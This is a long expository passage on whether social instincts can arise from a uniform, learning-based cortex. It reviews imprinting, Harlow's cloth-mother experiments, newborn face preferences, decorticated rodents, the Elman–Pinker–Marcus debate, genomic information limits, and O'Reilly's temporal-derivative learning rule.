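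The critical period for imprinting also has to end, or a young bird might replace its mother with the next large bird that walks past. Byrnes puts this period at 13 to 16 hours after hatching in geese, while McCabe describes a period of a few days in chicks and ducklings. Thyroid hormones help control the period. Experimenters have extended it with drugs that act on GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, but extra thyroid hormone cannot extend it beyond about ten days after hatching.

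What a young bird learns in this period can serve more than one motive. Chickens later prefer individuals that look slightly different from those they grew up with, which may help them avoid inbreeding. Damage to the IMM shortly after hatching also abolishes this preference. The learned pattern therefore influences a second preference, evolutionarily distant from following, and apparently does so differently, since the bird once followed the familiar individual but now favours a slightly unfamiliar one.

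A sensitive period can pick out a mother because she is reliably present when her young are a known age. Insults and broken promises may come from anyone at any time, so no such period could pick them out.

### Cloth mothers and attachment theory

Young monkeys also become attached to their mothers, and in the 1950s many psychologists thought this was because mothers provide milk. They considered hunger inborn and love for the mother a learned by-product of being fed. Harry Harlow tested this idea at the University of Wisconsin and presented his results in *The Nature of Love*, a 1958 address to the American Psychological Association.

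Harlow separated rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and gave each infant two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was made of bare wire mesh. Both were warm. The cloth mother held the milk bottle for four of the infants, and the wire mother held it for the other four. If love came from feeding, each group should have preferred the mother that fed it.

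Both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother. In *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, Harlow and Zimmerman (1959) followed the infants for 165 days, and those fed by the wire mother did not grow more attached to her with age. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) describes frightening the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

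The experiment rules out milk as the main source of the attachment, but the attachment could still be learned. Genes could make softness rewarding, as they do sweetness, and the infant could then learn to love whatever provided it. One of Harlow's infants lived for 180 days with a cloth mother whose head was a blank wooden ball, because the laboratory had not had time to make a face. When Harlow later gave the infant cloth mothers with painted faces, it kept turning their heads to the blank side. This is only one animal, but it suggests that monkeys learn which face to love.

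But a soft surface wasn't enough for normal development. Monkeys raised with a cloth mother rarely mated normally as adults, and many of the females that became mothers neglected or attacked their infants. Their social motives must also have depended on experiences the cloth mother couldn't provide, such as playing with other young monkeys.

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby was working on the same question in children. He read Lorenz in the early 1950s, and in 1958 he proposed that sucking, clinging, following, crying and smiling are inborn responses that keep babies close to their mothers. These responses begin separately and gradually focus on one person during the first year. Bowlby took the idea that they need no reward from food, and the idea of a sensitive period, from ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions. He argued that the responses evolved to protect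 infants from predators.

Bowlby didn't think a baby imprints like a gosling. A human attachment takes months to form, and most children form several. He compared the mature attachment to a thermostat, with the child moving closer when the mother gets too far away and exploring when she is near. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't explain how the child's learned knowledge of one face reaches the circuits that produce distress or comfort.

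### How newborns might learn about faces

Johnson, who had worked on the chicks, moved on to human babies. He and the psychologist John Morton published a two-process theory of face recognition in 1991. It has five steps:

1. A baby is born with a crude detector, which Johnson and Morton called *Conspec* (from "conspecific", another member of the same species). It responds to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth.
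2. Conspec lies below the cortex, probably in a pathway through the superior colliculus, and receives a blurry version of what the eyes see.
3. When something in view matches the pattern, Conspec turns the baby's eyes and head towards it.
4. The baby's visual cortex therefore receives a great many images of faces. A learning system there, called *Conlern*, picks up what faces look like in detail and how one differs from another.
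5. After a month or two the cortex increasingly controls where the baby looks, and the original reflex fades.

The theory rested partly on an experiment that Carolyn Goren and colleagues had published in 1975. They tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. An experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped card in an arc from straight ahead of the baby to as far as 90 degrees to the side. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow a blank card or one with the same features scrambled.

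This finding seemed so unlikely that many psychologists ignored it. Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 in two maternity hospitals, with babies less than an hour old, and again found that the babies followed the face further. They then tested babies over the first five months and found that this preference declined during the second month. The timing fits the last step of the theory. Some researchers think the cortex suppresses the reflex, and others think it outcompetes it. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* discusses evidence that traces of the reflex survive in adults.

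Evidence that the detector is below the cortex is mostly indirect. The visual cortex is immature at birth, as *Fast Detector/First Responder* notes, so something else probably controls a newborn's gaze. In 1998 Francesca Simion and colleagues tested newborns with one eye covered. The newborns preferred faces only on the outer side of the uncovered eye's view, which has the stronger connection to the superior colliculus.

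Chicks are useful because experimenters can make sure they have never seen a face, whereas even a baby a few minutes old may have seen one. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) tested newborn babies and newly hatched chicks with the same images. Both responded more to a face than to a patch of visual noise with some of the same basic visual properties.

### Faces or top-heavy patterns

Simion and her colleagues in Padua came to doubt that newborns have a detector specifically for faces. They proposed that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, such as a face, which has two eyes above one mouth. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Simion showed newborns photographs of faces, some with the features moved around. The babies preferred a scrambled face with most of its features near the top to one with most near the bottom, but they did not prefer a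 normal face to a top-heavy scrambled one.

This is a serious problem for a detector that requires eyes and a mouth in the right places. A general top-heavy bias does not explain all the findings either. In 2005 Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns lost their preference for upright face-like patterns when the features were light on a dark background. If newborns were responding only to top-heaviness, the preference should have remained. Defenders of Conspec have since described it as a detector for the shading of a face lit from above, or for eyes looking at the baby. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months babies still prefer faces but no longer prefer other top-heavy patterns. Both accounts can explain this change by learning.

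A bias toward faces and a general bias toward top-heavy patterns would train the cortex about equally well. Most of the top-heavy patterns that come close to a newborn are faces, so a baby that looks at them will learn about faces. The dispute matters more if the same circuit is supposed to trigger social feelings. When a circuit tuned to faces responds, somebody is probably there, but a circuit tuned to top-heavy patterns would also respond to objects with more detail in their upper half.

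### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

The more direct test is to raise an animal without letting it see any faces. Yoichi Sugita did this with infant macaques for 6 to 24 months, using human carers who wore masks. In 2008 he reported that the monkeys preferred faces to objects when they first saw photographs of both. They could also tell individual human faces apart as well as individual monkey faces. Sugita then let each monkey see only human or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys became good at distinguishing faces of the species they had seen and had lasting difficulty with the other.

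Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues also raised macaques with masked carers, but got a different result in 2017. They scanned the monkeys' brains as the animals grew. Normal macaques develop patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. The deprived monkeys did not, although they developed patches for other categories and their visual cortex had its normal map of the visual field. When shown pictures, normal monkeys looked mostly at faces, while the deprived monkeys looked at hands instead. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate.

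The studies conflict only in part. Sugita measured which of two photographs a monkey looked at and whether it noticed a change of face, and did not examine the cortex. A monkey might tell two unfamiliar faces apart with general visual skills, without any patches specialised for faces. But the studies do conflict on what the monkeys preferred to look at. Both used few animals, and the carers may have given them different things to find interesting, such as the hands that had fed and handled Arcaro's monkeys all their lives.

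Neither study tested the monkeys in their first hours, when the reflex should be strongest according to the two-process theory. If the reflex fades in monkeys as it does in human babies, it could have been present at birth in Arcaro's monkeys and gone by the time of the tests. But Sugita's result is hard to explain by a reflex that fades early, because his monkeys preferred faces after as long as two years without seeing any.

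Arcaro's findings about the cortex fit cortical uniformity well. The face patches normally appear in much the same places in every monkey, and Arcaro and colleagues proposed that the inborn map of the visual field is enough to explain this, without genes assigning those places to faces. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the parts of the map that handle the centre of gaze, and the patches form there.

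### Hamsters and rats without a neocortex

If the circuits for some social behaviour lie below the cortex, that behaviour should survive the loss of the cortex. Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sarah Hamilton tested this in 1981 by destroying the developing neocortex of newborn hamsters. MacLean (1982), in *Evolution of the Psychencephalon*, writes that the hamsters grew up to show every form of behaviour typical of their species. They began to play at the usual age, and later mated and raised their young.

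Some hamsters also lost older cortex along the midline of the brain. They did not play, and the females were worse mothers. MacLean took this as support for his theory that the human brain contains a reptilian, an early mammalian and a late mammalian brain, one on top of another. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that theory, but the result still suggests that hamsters need some cortex to play, even if they don't need the neocortex.

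Young rats play by trying to nuzzle the back of each other's neck, and often one pins the other on its back. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex of newborn rats and counted the pins when they were older. When two of these rats played together, they pinned each other about half as often as normal rats, and for less time. But they tried to start play as much as normal rats, and when one of them played with a normal rat, there was no difference in the number of pins.

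Panksepp and colleagues thought that clumsiness and a weaker sense of touch might explain the drop in pinning. Removing only the parietal cortex, which includes areas for touch, reduced pinning by 65 percent. Numbing these rats' upper backs as well stopped pinning entirely, but the same numbing only reduced it in normal rats.

Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992) explained the drop in pinning differently in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*. They recorded how each rat attacked and defended itself, and found that rats without a cortex did both as often as normal rats. But young rats without a cortex defended themselves as adults do, in ways that less often end with one rat pinned on its back. Normal young rats roll over, which keeps the game going. So the cortex seems to make a young rat's play more juvenile, and the drop in pinning does not mean that rats without a cortex wanted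 to play less.

The wish to play also needs little social learning. Ikemoto and Panksepp (*The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*) raised rats alone from the age of 15 days, and at their first meetings these rats played at least as much as others. Damage below the cortex can disrupt play more than losing the whole cortex. Siviy and Panksepp (*Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*) found that damage to one small part of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73 percent. We can't tell from pins alone whether those rats had lost the wish to play or the ability.

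Without a cortex, rats mainly lose the ability to adapt their play to the situation. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022), in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, conclude that the cortex, especially its prefrontal part, is critical for adjusting to who the partner is and what it does. A normal rat defends itself differently against a dominant rat than against a subordinate one. It must have learned which rat is which, and that knowledge must somehow influence the play circuits. Human social motives need this kind of connection, which rats lose without a cortex.

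### From play to guilt

Jaak Panksepp built a general theory of emotion on findings like these. He proposed seven inborn emotional systems shared by all mammals and wrote their names in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. His main evidence was that electrically stimulating particular places below the cortex produces whole patterns of behaviour, such as attack or flight, and that animals will work to get some kinds of stimulation and avoid others.

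Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, claims that all seven emotional systems, even PLAY, "remain intact" after early removal of the neocortex. This goes further than his 1994 figures support, unless "intact" refers only to the motivation. Critics such as the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accept that circuits for defence and similar behaviour are inborn, but doubt that these circuits alone produce conscious feelings.

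Some evidence from people supports the same conclusion as the rat studies. Damage before birth leaves a few children with almost no cortex. In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reported that these children smile, laugh, cry and respond differently to familiar people, though many still have fragments of cortex.

Panksepp's list of basic emotional systems doesn't include guilt, shame or pride. He thought such feelings arise when the basic systems combine with learning and thought. Guilt might then be a mixture of FEAR and GRIEF that children learn to feel about their own misdeeds. Or it might depend on another inborn reaction that rats lack, or that nobody has thought to look for in them. The finding that rats play normally without a cortex is compatible with both explanations.

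Play also has triggers that don't require concepts, such as another rat's touch on the back of the neck. Guilt can start from a thought alone, and removing the cortex would remove both the thought and any connection between it and the circuits below the cortex. To study that connection, researchers need animals or people who still have a cortex.

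## One algorithm or many: the dispute from 1996 to 2026

Removing an animal's cortex shows what the rest of its brain can do alone, but not whether the missing tissue was one general learner or a collection of specialised ones. Psychologists have argued about this mainly on other evidence. The best-known case against inborn knowledge in the cortex is *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman, Bates and colleagues, 1996), which Mark Johnson co-wrote a few years after his work on chicks and newborn babies. The group were connectionists, who model the mind with artificial neural networks, computer programs in which simple units pass numbers to each other. The networks learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units.

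### What could be inborn

Elman and colleagues complained that psychologists often called an ability innate without saying which feature of the brain they meant. They distinguished three kinds of inborn constraint:

- *Representations*: genes fix individual connections between neurons, so the cortex contains particular knowledge before any experience.
- *Architecture*: genes fix the types of neuron, the layers, and which regions connect to which.
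- *Timing*: genes control when cells divide, when connections grow and when each sense starts working.

They accepted that the brain's architecture and the timing of its development could be inborn, but thought inborn representations were very unlikely in the cortex, because experiments with rewired ferrets and transplanted tissue had shown how much its fine connections depend on input. They defined knowledge as a specific pattern of connections, so they concluded that probably no higher-level knowledge is inborn. A nativist, someone who believes in inborn knowledge, can reject that definition, because some knowledge might develop in every child without learning even if no gene fixes its exact connections.

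At the time, the most striking evidence for inborn grammar came from a London family, known as KE, with an inherited speech disorder. In 1990 Myrna Gopnik reported that affected members had trouble mainly with the rules for regular plurals and past tenses, and newspapers wrote about a gene for grammar. In fuller tests described by Elman and colleagues, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues found that affected members did worse than their relatives on 12 of 13 language tests, scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and nonverbal IQ, and had trouble moving their mouths and tongues. They also did badly on irregular verbs as well as regular ones. Gopnik's past-tense test had used only four verbs. So damage to one gene can disrupt grammar even if the gene has no special role in grammar. Likewise, a gene whose loss weakened guilt or affection might have no special role in either.

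Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, proposed that developmental timing explains some of what others attribute to inborn grammar. He trained a network on an artificial language with clauses inside clauses, as in "the cat who the dogs chase runs toward me". The network failed when trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when its memory at first covered only a few words and then gradually lengthened, as a child's does. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks learned such languages at least as well without this restriction, so the benefit of a short early memory is doubtful.

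None of this commits Elman to cortical uniformity. His table of inborn constraints puts learning rules under architecture, which he thinks genes do control, so two areas could have different inborn rules. Inborn rules are also hard to distinguish from inborn knowledge. A rule that could be used only to learn grammar would differ little from inborn knowledge of grammar. In a reply to a review of the 1996 book, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues discuss the reviewer's objection that inborn knowledge and inborn learning mechanisms lie on a continuum.

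### What Pinker took plasticity to prove

The psychologist Steven Pinker drew a nearly opposite conclusion from the same experiments. In *The Slate's Last Stand*, a chapter of *The Blank Slate*, Pinker (2002) argues that plasticity, the brain's capacity to change with experience, is just learning described at the level of cells. He reasons that because everybody already knew that people learn, finding that violin practice changes the brain is no evidence about how much of the mind is inborn.

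Pinker also argued that cortex with a new input goes on doing roughly what it did before. In the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex's map of the visual field was far more precise from left to right than up and down. The left-right direction lay along the axis that normally represents pitch, the only axis along which auditory cortex receives neatly ordered signals. He saw this as a fixed inborn structure that input can only tune. A defender of uniformity would call it part of the wiring plan, and the ferret results don't show which description is better.

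Pinker's strongest evidence against a general learner comes from children who had damage to the same area on both sides of the brain, so the matching area on the other side could not take over. One boy had meningitis when he was a day old. At sixteen he had normal verbal intelligence but could not recognise faces, including those of the cast of *Baywatch*, which he had watched for an hour a day for a year and a half. Two other people had damage to the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, one at 15 months and the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had average IQs, but they stole, had no friends, and struggled with simple moral problems, such as what two people should do when they want to watch different television channels.

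These cases are strong evidence that one part of the cortex cannot simply replace another. Cortical uniformity doesn't require the parts to be interchangeable, because it allows for an inborn wiring plan. The cortex above the eyes has rich connections with the amygdala and hypothalamus, which most of the cortex lacks. If a child loses this area, the remaining cortex might run the same algorithm but have no adequate route to those structures. The damage removes both an area's connections and whatever algorithm it ran, so the cases can't show which loss mattered.

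Pinker also thought that generic neural networks were too weak to explain language. One network produced "freezled" as the past tense of the invented verb "to frilg", where people say "frilged". He admitted that more elaborate networks could do better, but compared them to the stone soup of the children's story, which a hobo makes from a stone by adding one real ingredient after another. The real ingredients stand for the networks' design choices, which in a brain would have to be inborn.

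Large language models, the networks behind modern chatbots, have weakened part of this argument. They learn by one general procedure and handle new verbs and nested clauses easily, so a general learner can master grammar, given enough examples. But these models are trained on far more words than any child hears, and engineers chose their architecture carefully, so they don't show how little inborn structure a child could start with and still learn grammar.

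The two sides disagree less about motives than their books' reputations suggest. Pinker writes that most proposals in evolutionary psychology concern drives such as fear, sex, love and aggression, and that these depend largely on circuits below the cortex. Elman and colleagues' argument is about connections within the cortex and does not apply to those circuits.

### Human universals

The most widely read objection to a general learner came from anthropology. The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a list of features that he believed every known society shares. If people were born with only a general ability to learn, one might expect societies to differ almost without limit. Brown's list (*Human Universals*, 1991, reprinted in 2002) includes affection, attachment, baby talk and beliefs about death. Pinker printed it as an appendix to *The Blank Slate*, which brought it to a much wider audience,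 as Brown recalled in *Human Universals (1991)* (Literary Universals, 2017).

A feature can be universal without being inborn. For example, people everywhere have beliefs about death because people die everywhere, and a general learner would notice this. In *The Blank Slate*, Pinker accepts that many universals arise from interactions between minds, bodies and the world, but thinks that the length and detail of *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals* should still shock anyone who believes that cultures can vary without limit. The list's headnote describes its entries as mostly "surface" features of behaviour and speech that ethnographers had noticed, not deeper features of the mind.

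Each entry on Brown's list is therefore best judged separately, by whether experiences that all people share would be enough to teach it. Attachment is plausibly inborn, especially given Harlow's monkey experiments, but all babies also depend on someone to feed and carry them, and that experience might teach it. The list is evidence against a general learner with no inborn motives, but not against a uniform cortex guided by inborn drives.

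In *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), the mathematician and cosmologist George Ellis and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms combine a learning cortex with inborn emotions. They argue that the neocortex cannot contain inborn cognitive modules, including one for acquiring language, but that primary emotional systems guide its development. These are the systems described by Panksepp, with whom Solms worked, so the division resembles Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems. But Byrnes treats the learning cortex as a hypothesis, while Ellis and Solms claim, on developmental and genetic grounds, that inborn modules are impossible. The genetic argument depends on how much information the genome can hold.

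### The size of a wiring list

The number of genes is a poor guide. Pinker points out that the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 18,000 genes but only 302 neurons, while the estimate for humans at the time was 34,000 genes, which has since fallen to about 20,000. Counting bits, or yes-or-no choices, works better.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, and a common round figure for the synapses, the connections between neurons, is 100 trillion. The cost of a complete wiring list follows in three steps:

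1. Picking out one neuron among 16 billion takes about 34 bits, because halving 16 billion 34 times leaves about one.
2. Naming a target for each of 100 trillion synapses therefore takes 34 × 100 trillion, or 3.4 quadrillion bits.
3. Dividing by 6 billion shows that the list is about 570,000 times too long for the genome.

Even if each synapse could only go to one of 100,000 nearby neurons, naming its target would take about 17 bits, and the list would still be more than 250,000 times too long for the genome. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has roughly 7,000 synapses, and naming one neuron among 302 takes just over eight bits, so its whole list would take up less than 60,000 of the roughly 200 million bits in its genome.

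Pinker and Elman agree that genes can't contain a list of the human brain's parts. Elman also cites an estimate that a full description of the adult human body would take 5 × 10²⁸ bits. By that measure, the genome is also far too small to build a liver. Yet nearly everyone is born with one, so genes evidently don't build organs from a list of parts.

Genes can supply short rules that produce a lot of structure. Pinker describes an example from the visual system. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across each retina, so neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time. A rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together can help sort the incoming fibres into an orderly map. The genes need to supply the waves and the rule, but not the destination of each fibre.

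The same reasoning shows why the calculation can't establish uniformity. Suppose the cortex had 200 areas, each with its own learning rule, and each rule took 10,000 bits to specify. The total would be 2 million bits, or one part in 3,000 of the genome. One shared rule would take less space, but all 200 would fit easily, even if most of the genome does nothing useful.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used a similar calculation to argue that much of animal behaviour is inborn. Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn. Their genomes are too small to list every connection between neurons, so they must instead encode compressed rules for wiring the circuits. Zador called this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and suggested that it favours simple circuits that work in many situations.

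In 2024, he and his colleagues Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov published a test of the idea on artificial networks. They gave every unit in a large network a short code. A much smaller network, which represented the genome, took the codes of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the small network to generate a large one that was good at a task such as recognising images. They compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and some of the regenerated networks, before any training of their own, performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

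A short set of rules can produce a network that is useful from the start, at least for the simple tasks in these experiments. This weakens the claim that inborn modules are genetically impossible, but it isn't evidence that the human cortex works this way. If some cortical neurons did have inborn functions, genes could mark those neurons chemically, and inborn circuits could connect to them directly. The puzzle of the two cookies would then apply only to concepts that the cortex had to learn.

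### Ten computations

If genes supply rules for the cortex, they may supply one or many. Jeff Hawkins argued for one in *On Intelligence* (2004), a book for a general audience. He proposed that the cortex uses a single algorithm to find nested structure in any kind of input, and then uses that structure to predict what comes next. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes his examples at length. In music, notes form intervals, intervals form phrases and phrases form songs, just as letters form words and words form sentences in language.

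The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of generic neural networks, takes the idea seriously but thinks it is wrong. In his MIT talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus (2014) concedes that most of the cortex looks surprisingly similar. He also mentions work by Sean Hill, Henry Markram and colleagues, who could predict about three quarters of the pattern of connections in a patch of rodent touch cortex from its cell types. But he objects that after decades of searching, nobody has agreed on what the common circuit is. He also doubts that a single pattern-recognising circuit would need 700 or 800 kinds of neuron.

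His other objection is about generalising from a few examples. Marcus trained networks to copy a binary number from input to output. When all the examples were even numbers, the networks failed on odd ones, because even numbers end in 0 in binary and the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Seven-month-old babies, by contrast, could extend a simple abstract pattern to new items. The networks' failure applies to a particular kind of network, though. Marcus describes a newer one, by Randall O'Reilly, Jonathan Cohen and others, that does generalise, and he attributes this to its built-in machinery for handling symbols.

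Marcus proposes instead that the cortex is made of reconfigurable blocks, each capable of several distinct operations. The blocks might have evolved the way gene families do, when an original is duplicated and the copies gradually diverge. This proposal conflicts more with uniformity if genes give each area its own configuration than if learning configures the blocks, because blocks configured by learning are close to a general learner.

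Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, made the case in *Science*. In an accompanying list of questions and answers, they named ten kinds of computation that the cortex seems to need, with possible mechanisms for each. Byrnes replied in 2020 that one algorithm could account for all ten. The algorithm he had in mind builds a large number of small models, each of which predicts whether other models or incoming signals will be active. Compatible models can combine, so that "purple" and "jar" together make "purple jar". Half of the list, with his answers, looks like this:

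| Computation | Suggested mechanism | Byrnes's answer in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Activity in the prefrontal cortex that sustains itself | Active models fade gradually instead of switching off |
| Decision-making | Reward learning in loops between the prefrontal cortex and deeper structures | The deeper structures boost models that have led to reward, and models that contradict each other compete |
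| Putting events in order | Chains of activity in language and motor areas | Every part of the cortex can learn sequences |
| Gain control, which keeps signals within a usable range | Dividing a neuron's activity by that of its neighbours, in many areas | This is part of the common algorithm |
| Variable binding, such as putting a particular word in the role of subject | Several, including pointers in prefrontal loops | Models for "you" and "jump" combine with more general ones for nouns, verbs and sentences |

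Byrnes was right that ten computations don't necessarily require ten algorithms. A single learning procedure can produce networks for memory, choice or counting, depending on their inputs and what they have to predict. Marcus and colleagues themselves described gain control, one of the ten, as common to many areas, so it doesn't distinguish those areas from one another.

Byrnes's individual answers are much weaker. They are short verbal sketches, and he didn't simulate any of them. He said he hadn't really looked into working memory. His account of "you jump" doesn't explain how the brain would track who chased whom in "the dog chased the cat", where either noun could fill either role. He later added a warning at the top of the reply that he had written it early in teaching himself neuroscience and that it contained mistakes and confusions. He still believes in cortical uniformity, but the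 reply is better read as a list of things a common algorithm would have to explain.

### Similar learners with different objectives

Adam Marblestone, who had helped write the *Science* article, proposed a middle position two years later with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording. Their paper, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), centres on the *cost function*, a measure of how badly a learner is doing, which learning reduces. They suggested that many brain areas may learn in similar ways, but that each has its own cost functions, which genes help to specify and which change as a child develops.

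Two areas with the same learning procedure could then become quite different. One might learn to predict the next sound, and the other whether an adult is about to smile. An observer who saw only the results might easily mistake the areas for separately evolved modules.

The 2016 paper discusses a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues that shows how a simple inborn objective can lead to more complicated knowledge. The model starts with a detector for events in which something moving makes a stationary object move. The detector doesn't need any built-in information about hands or gaze. Hands cause many such events, so the detector picks out examples from which the model can learn what hands look like. People tend to look at what they are grasping, so the model can then use hands to learn to tell which way a face is looking.

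Marblestone, Wayne and Kording also allowed for specialised structures, such as separate systems for memory and for routing information, so their position isn't strict cortical uniformity. How close it comes depends partly on where the cost functions are. The cortex can be uniform if circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem generate them and send the resulting signals to it. But if each cortical area has its own inborn way of scoring its performance, the cortex contains much of the specialisation that Pinker and Marcus argue for.

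### One learning step

Marcus complained that nobody can say what the common algorithm is. O'Reilly (2026) offers an answer in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. He claims that only one current theory is adequate, the *temporal derivative model*, which he helped develop. In this model, the cortex repeatedly makes a prediction and then receives the outcome. The error is the change in each neuron's activity from prediction to outcome, so the brain doesn't need special neurons to signal it.

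One step takes about 200 milliseconds. Suppose that someone is watching a mug slide across a tilting tray:

1. For the first 100 milliseconds or so, neurons in the sixth layer of several visual areas send many weak signals to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Together these produce a pattern of activity there that represents the cortex's prediction, such as the mug sliding further.
2. Certain neurons in the fifth layer of a lower visual area then fire in a burst. They have few connections to the pulvinar, but these are very strong, so they replace the prediction with what has actually happened. The mug has tipped over.
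3. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the areas that made the prediction, first for the slide and then for the tip. Some cortical neurons become more active when the outcome arrives, and others less.
4. Cortical areas excite each other in both directions, so these changes spread to neurons deeper in the network that contributed to the prediction.
5. Synapses onto neurons whose activity rose get stronger, and synapses onto neurons whose activity fell get weaker. If the prediction was right, activity stays level and nothing changes.

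In the simplest version, which O'Reilly derived in 1996, the change in the strength of a synapse is

Δw = ε × x × (y₂ − y₁)

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y₁ and y₂ are the activity of the receiving neuron during the prediction and the outcome, and ε is the learning rate. Across a whole network, this approximates *backpropagation*, the standard method for training artificial networks, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error.

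A synapse needs some way to detect whether activity is rising or falling. O'Reilly proposes a competition between two enzymes that respond to the same calcium signal, CaMKII, which strengthens the synapse, and DAPK1, which weakens it. If CaMKII responds quickly and DAPK1 slowly, the difference between them follows the trend. As a rough illustration, suppose that CaMKII follows the average firing rate over the last 100 milliseconds and DAPK1 the average over the last 200. If firing rises from 25 to 50 spikes a second halfway through the 200 milliseconds, the two averages are 50 and 37.5, and the synapse strengthens. If it falls from 50 to 25, they are 25 and 37.5, and the synapse weakens. With steady firing, the averages are equal.

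The main new evidence is a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues on neurons kept alive outside the body. They made the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire at 25 or 50 spikes a second for 100 milliseconds, then at 25 or 50 for another 100. After ten repetitions, synapses had become stronger when the rate rose and weaker when it fell. They showed no net change when the rate stayed the same, even at a steady 50. If firing together were enough to strengthen a synapse, the steady 50 should have produced the most strengthening, because both neurons were most active in that condition.

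The result supports this kind of learning rule, but it doesn't show that the whole cortex uses it. The experimenters imposed the firing rates, whereas in a living animal the pulvinar and the cortex would have to produce them. O'Reilly's account of the enzymes also depends on their working at different speeds. His claim that no other theory is adequate relies heavily on his own criteria, including that the cortex's rule must approximate a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm. Someone who thinks the cortex has many specialised rules would not accept that criterion.

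O'Reilly himself describes evidence that some layer 5 output neurons learn by a different and much faster process, in which strong signals to their outermost branches make other synapses change within seconds. A cortex with two learning rules could still be uniform if every area had the same two rules in the same kinds of cell.

### Settings or a different algorithm

O'Reilly's equation helps clarify the difference between settings and algorithms. If Jang's experiment were repeated on tissue from the visual and prefrontal cortex, the prefrontal synapses might change half as much for the same rise in firing. The two areas would then differ in the value of ε. If the prefrontal synapses needed 200 milliseconds of each rate instead of 100, that would also be a difference in settings, because one rule with different numbers would describe both areas.

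But if steady firing at 50 spikes a second strengthened the prefrontal synapses, they would be changing while y₂ − y₁ was zero, and the equation can't produce that with any value of ε. The prefrontal cortex would need another rule, or at least another term in this one.

The other term creates a loophole. One could write a longer equation that adds the old fire-together rule with its own weight, then claim that this weight is zero in the visual cortex and ε is zero in the prefrontal cortex. Formally the areas would differ only in settings, but they would have no learning rule in common. Uniformity is testable only if its defenders say in advance which settings can vary, and keep them few. They can then measure each area's settings with some patterns of firing and check whether the equation correctly predicts the effect of other patterns.

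Changing a setting directly would be a stronger test. If the areas differ only in how quickly one enzyme responds, a drug that slows that enzyme in visual tissue should make the synapses there behave like prefrontal ones for every pattern of firing. If they match only for the pattern the experimenters first used, the areas probably differ in more than that setting.

In a living animal, the comparison also has to allow for the possibility, raised by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, that two areas with the same rule and the same settings learn different things because they receive different error or reward signals. Isolated tissue avoids this problem because the experimenter controls the signals, so any difference in how the synapses change must come from the tissue itself.

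## Seven routes from genes to social motives: a proposal of 2019

Suppose such tests showed that every area of the cortex does follow one rule. People would still want status and feel guilty, and the rule would not explain why. Byrnes took up this question in 2019, in the essay that introduced the two cookies. When he first read about cortical uniformity he hadn't taken it very seriously, because he couldn't see how instincts could exist if it was true. His essay lists seven ways they could:

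| Route | Example | What genes must specify | What is left to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wiring | Enjoying sweetness | Nerves from the taste buds to circuits that make sweetness pleasant | Nothing |
| Learning supervised from below the cortex | Wanting chocolate | The same nerves, and a path that carries the reaction to the cortex | Which foods are sweet |
| Same learner, same world | Thinking that animals have a hidden essence | A general learning algorithm | The whole idea |
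| Shared culture | Knowing about fire | The ability to learn from other people | Everything about fire |
| Two-process learning | Interest in faces | A crude detector that directs attention | What faces look like |
| Time windows | Imprinting | A crude cue, and when the window opens and closes | Which individual it is |
| Empathetic grounding | Gratitude, sympathy, guilt | Reactions to combinations of one's own and other people's feelings | A model of feelings, and whose they are |

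### Sweetness, chocolate and fire

Direct wiring is the least controversial route. Byrnes believes that the nerves from the taste buds send one branch to the cortex and another to circuits below it. The cortex can then learn about sweet things, but the pleasure of tasting them doesn't depend on what it learns.

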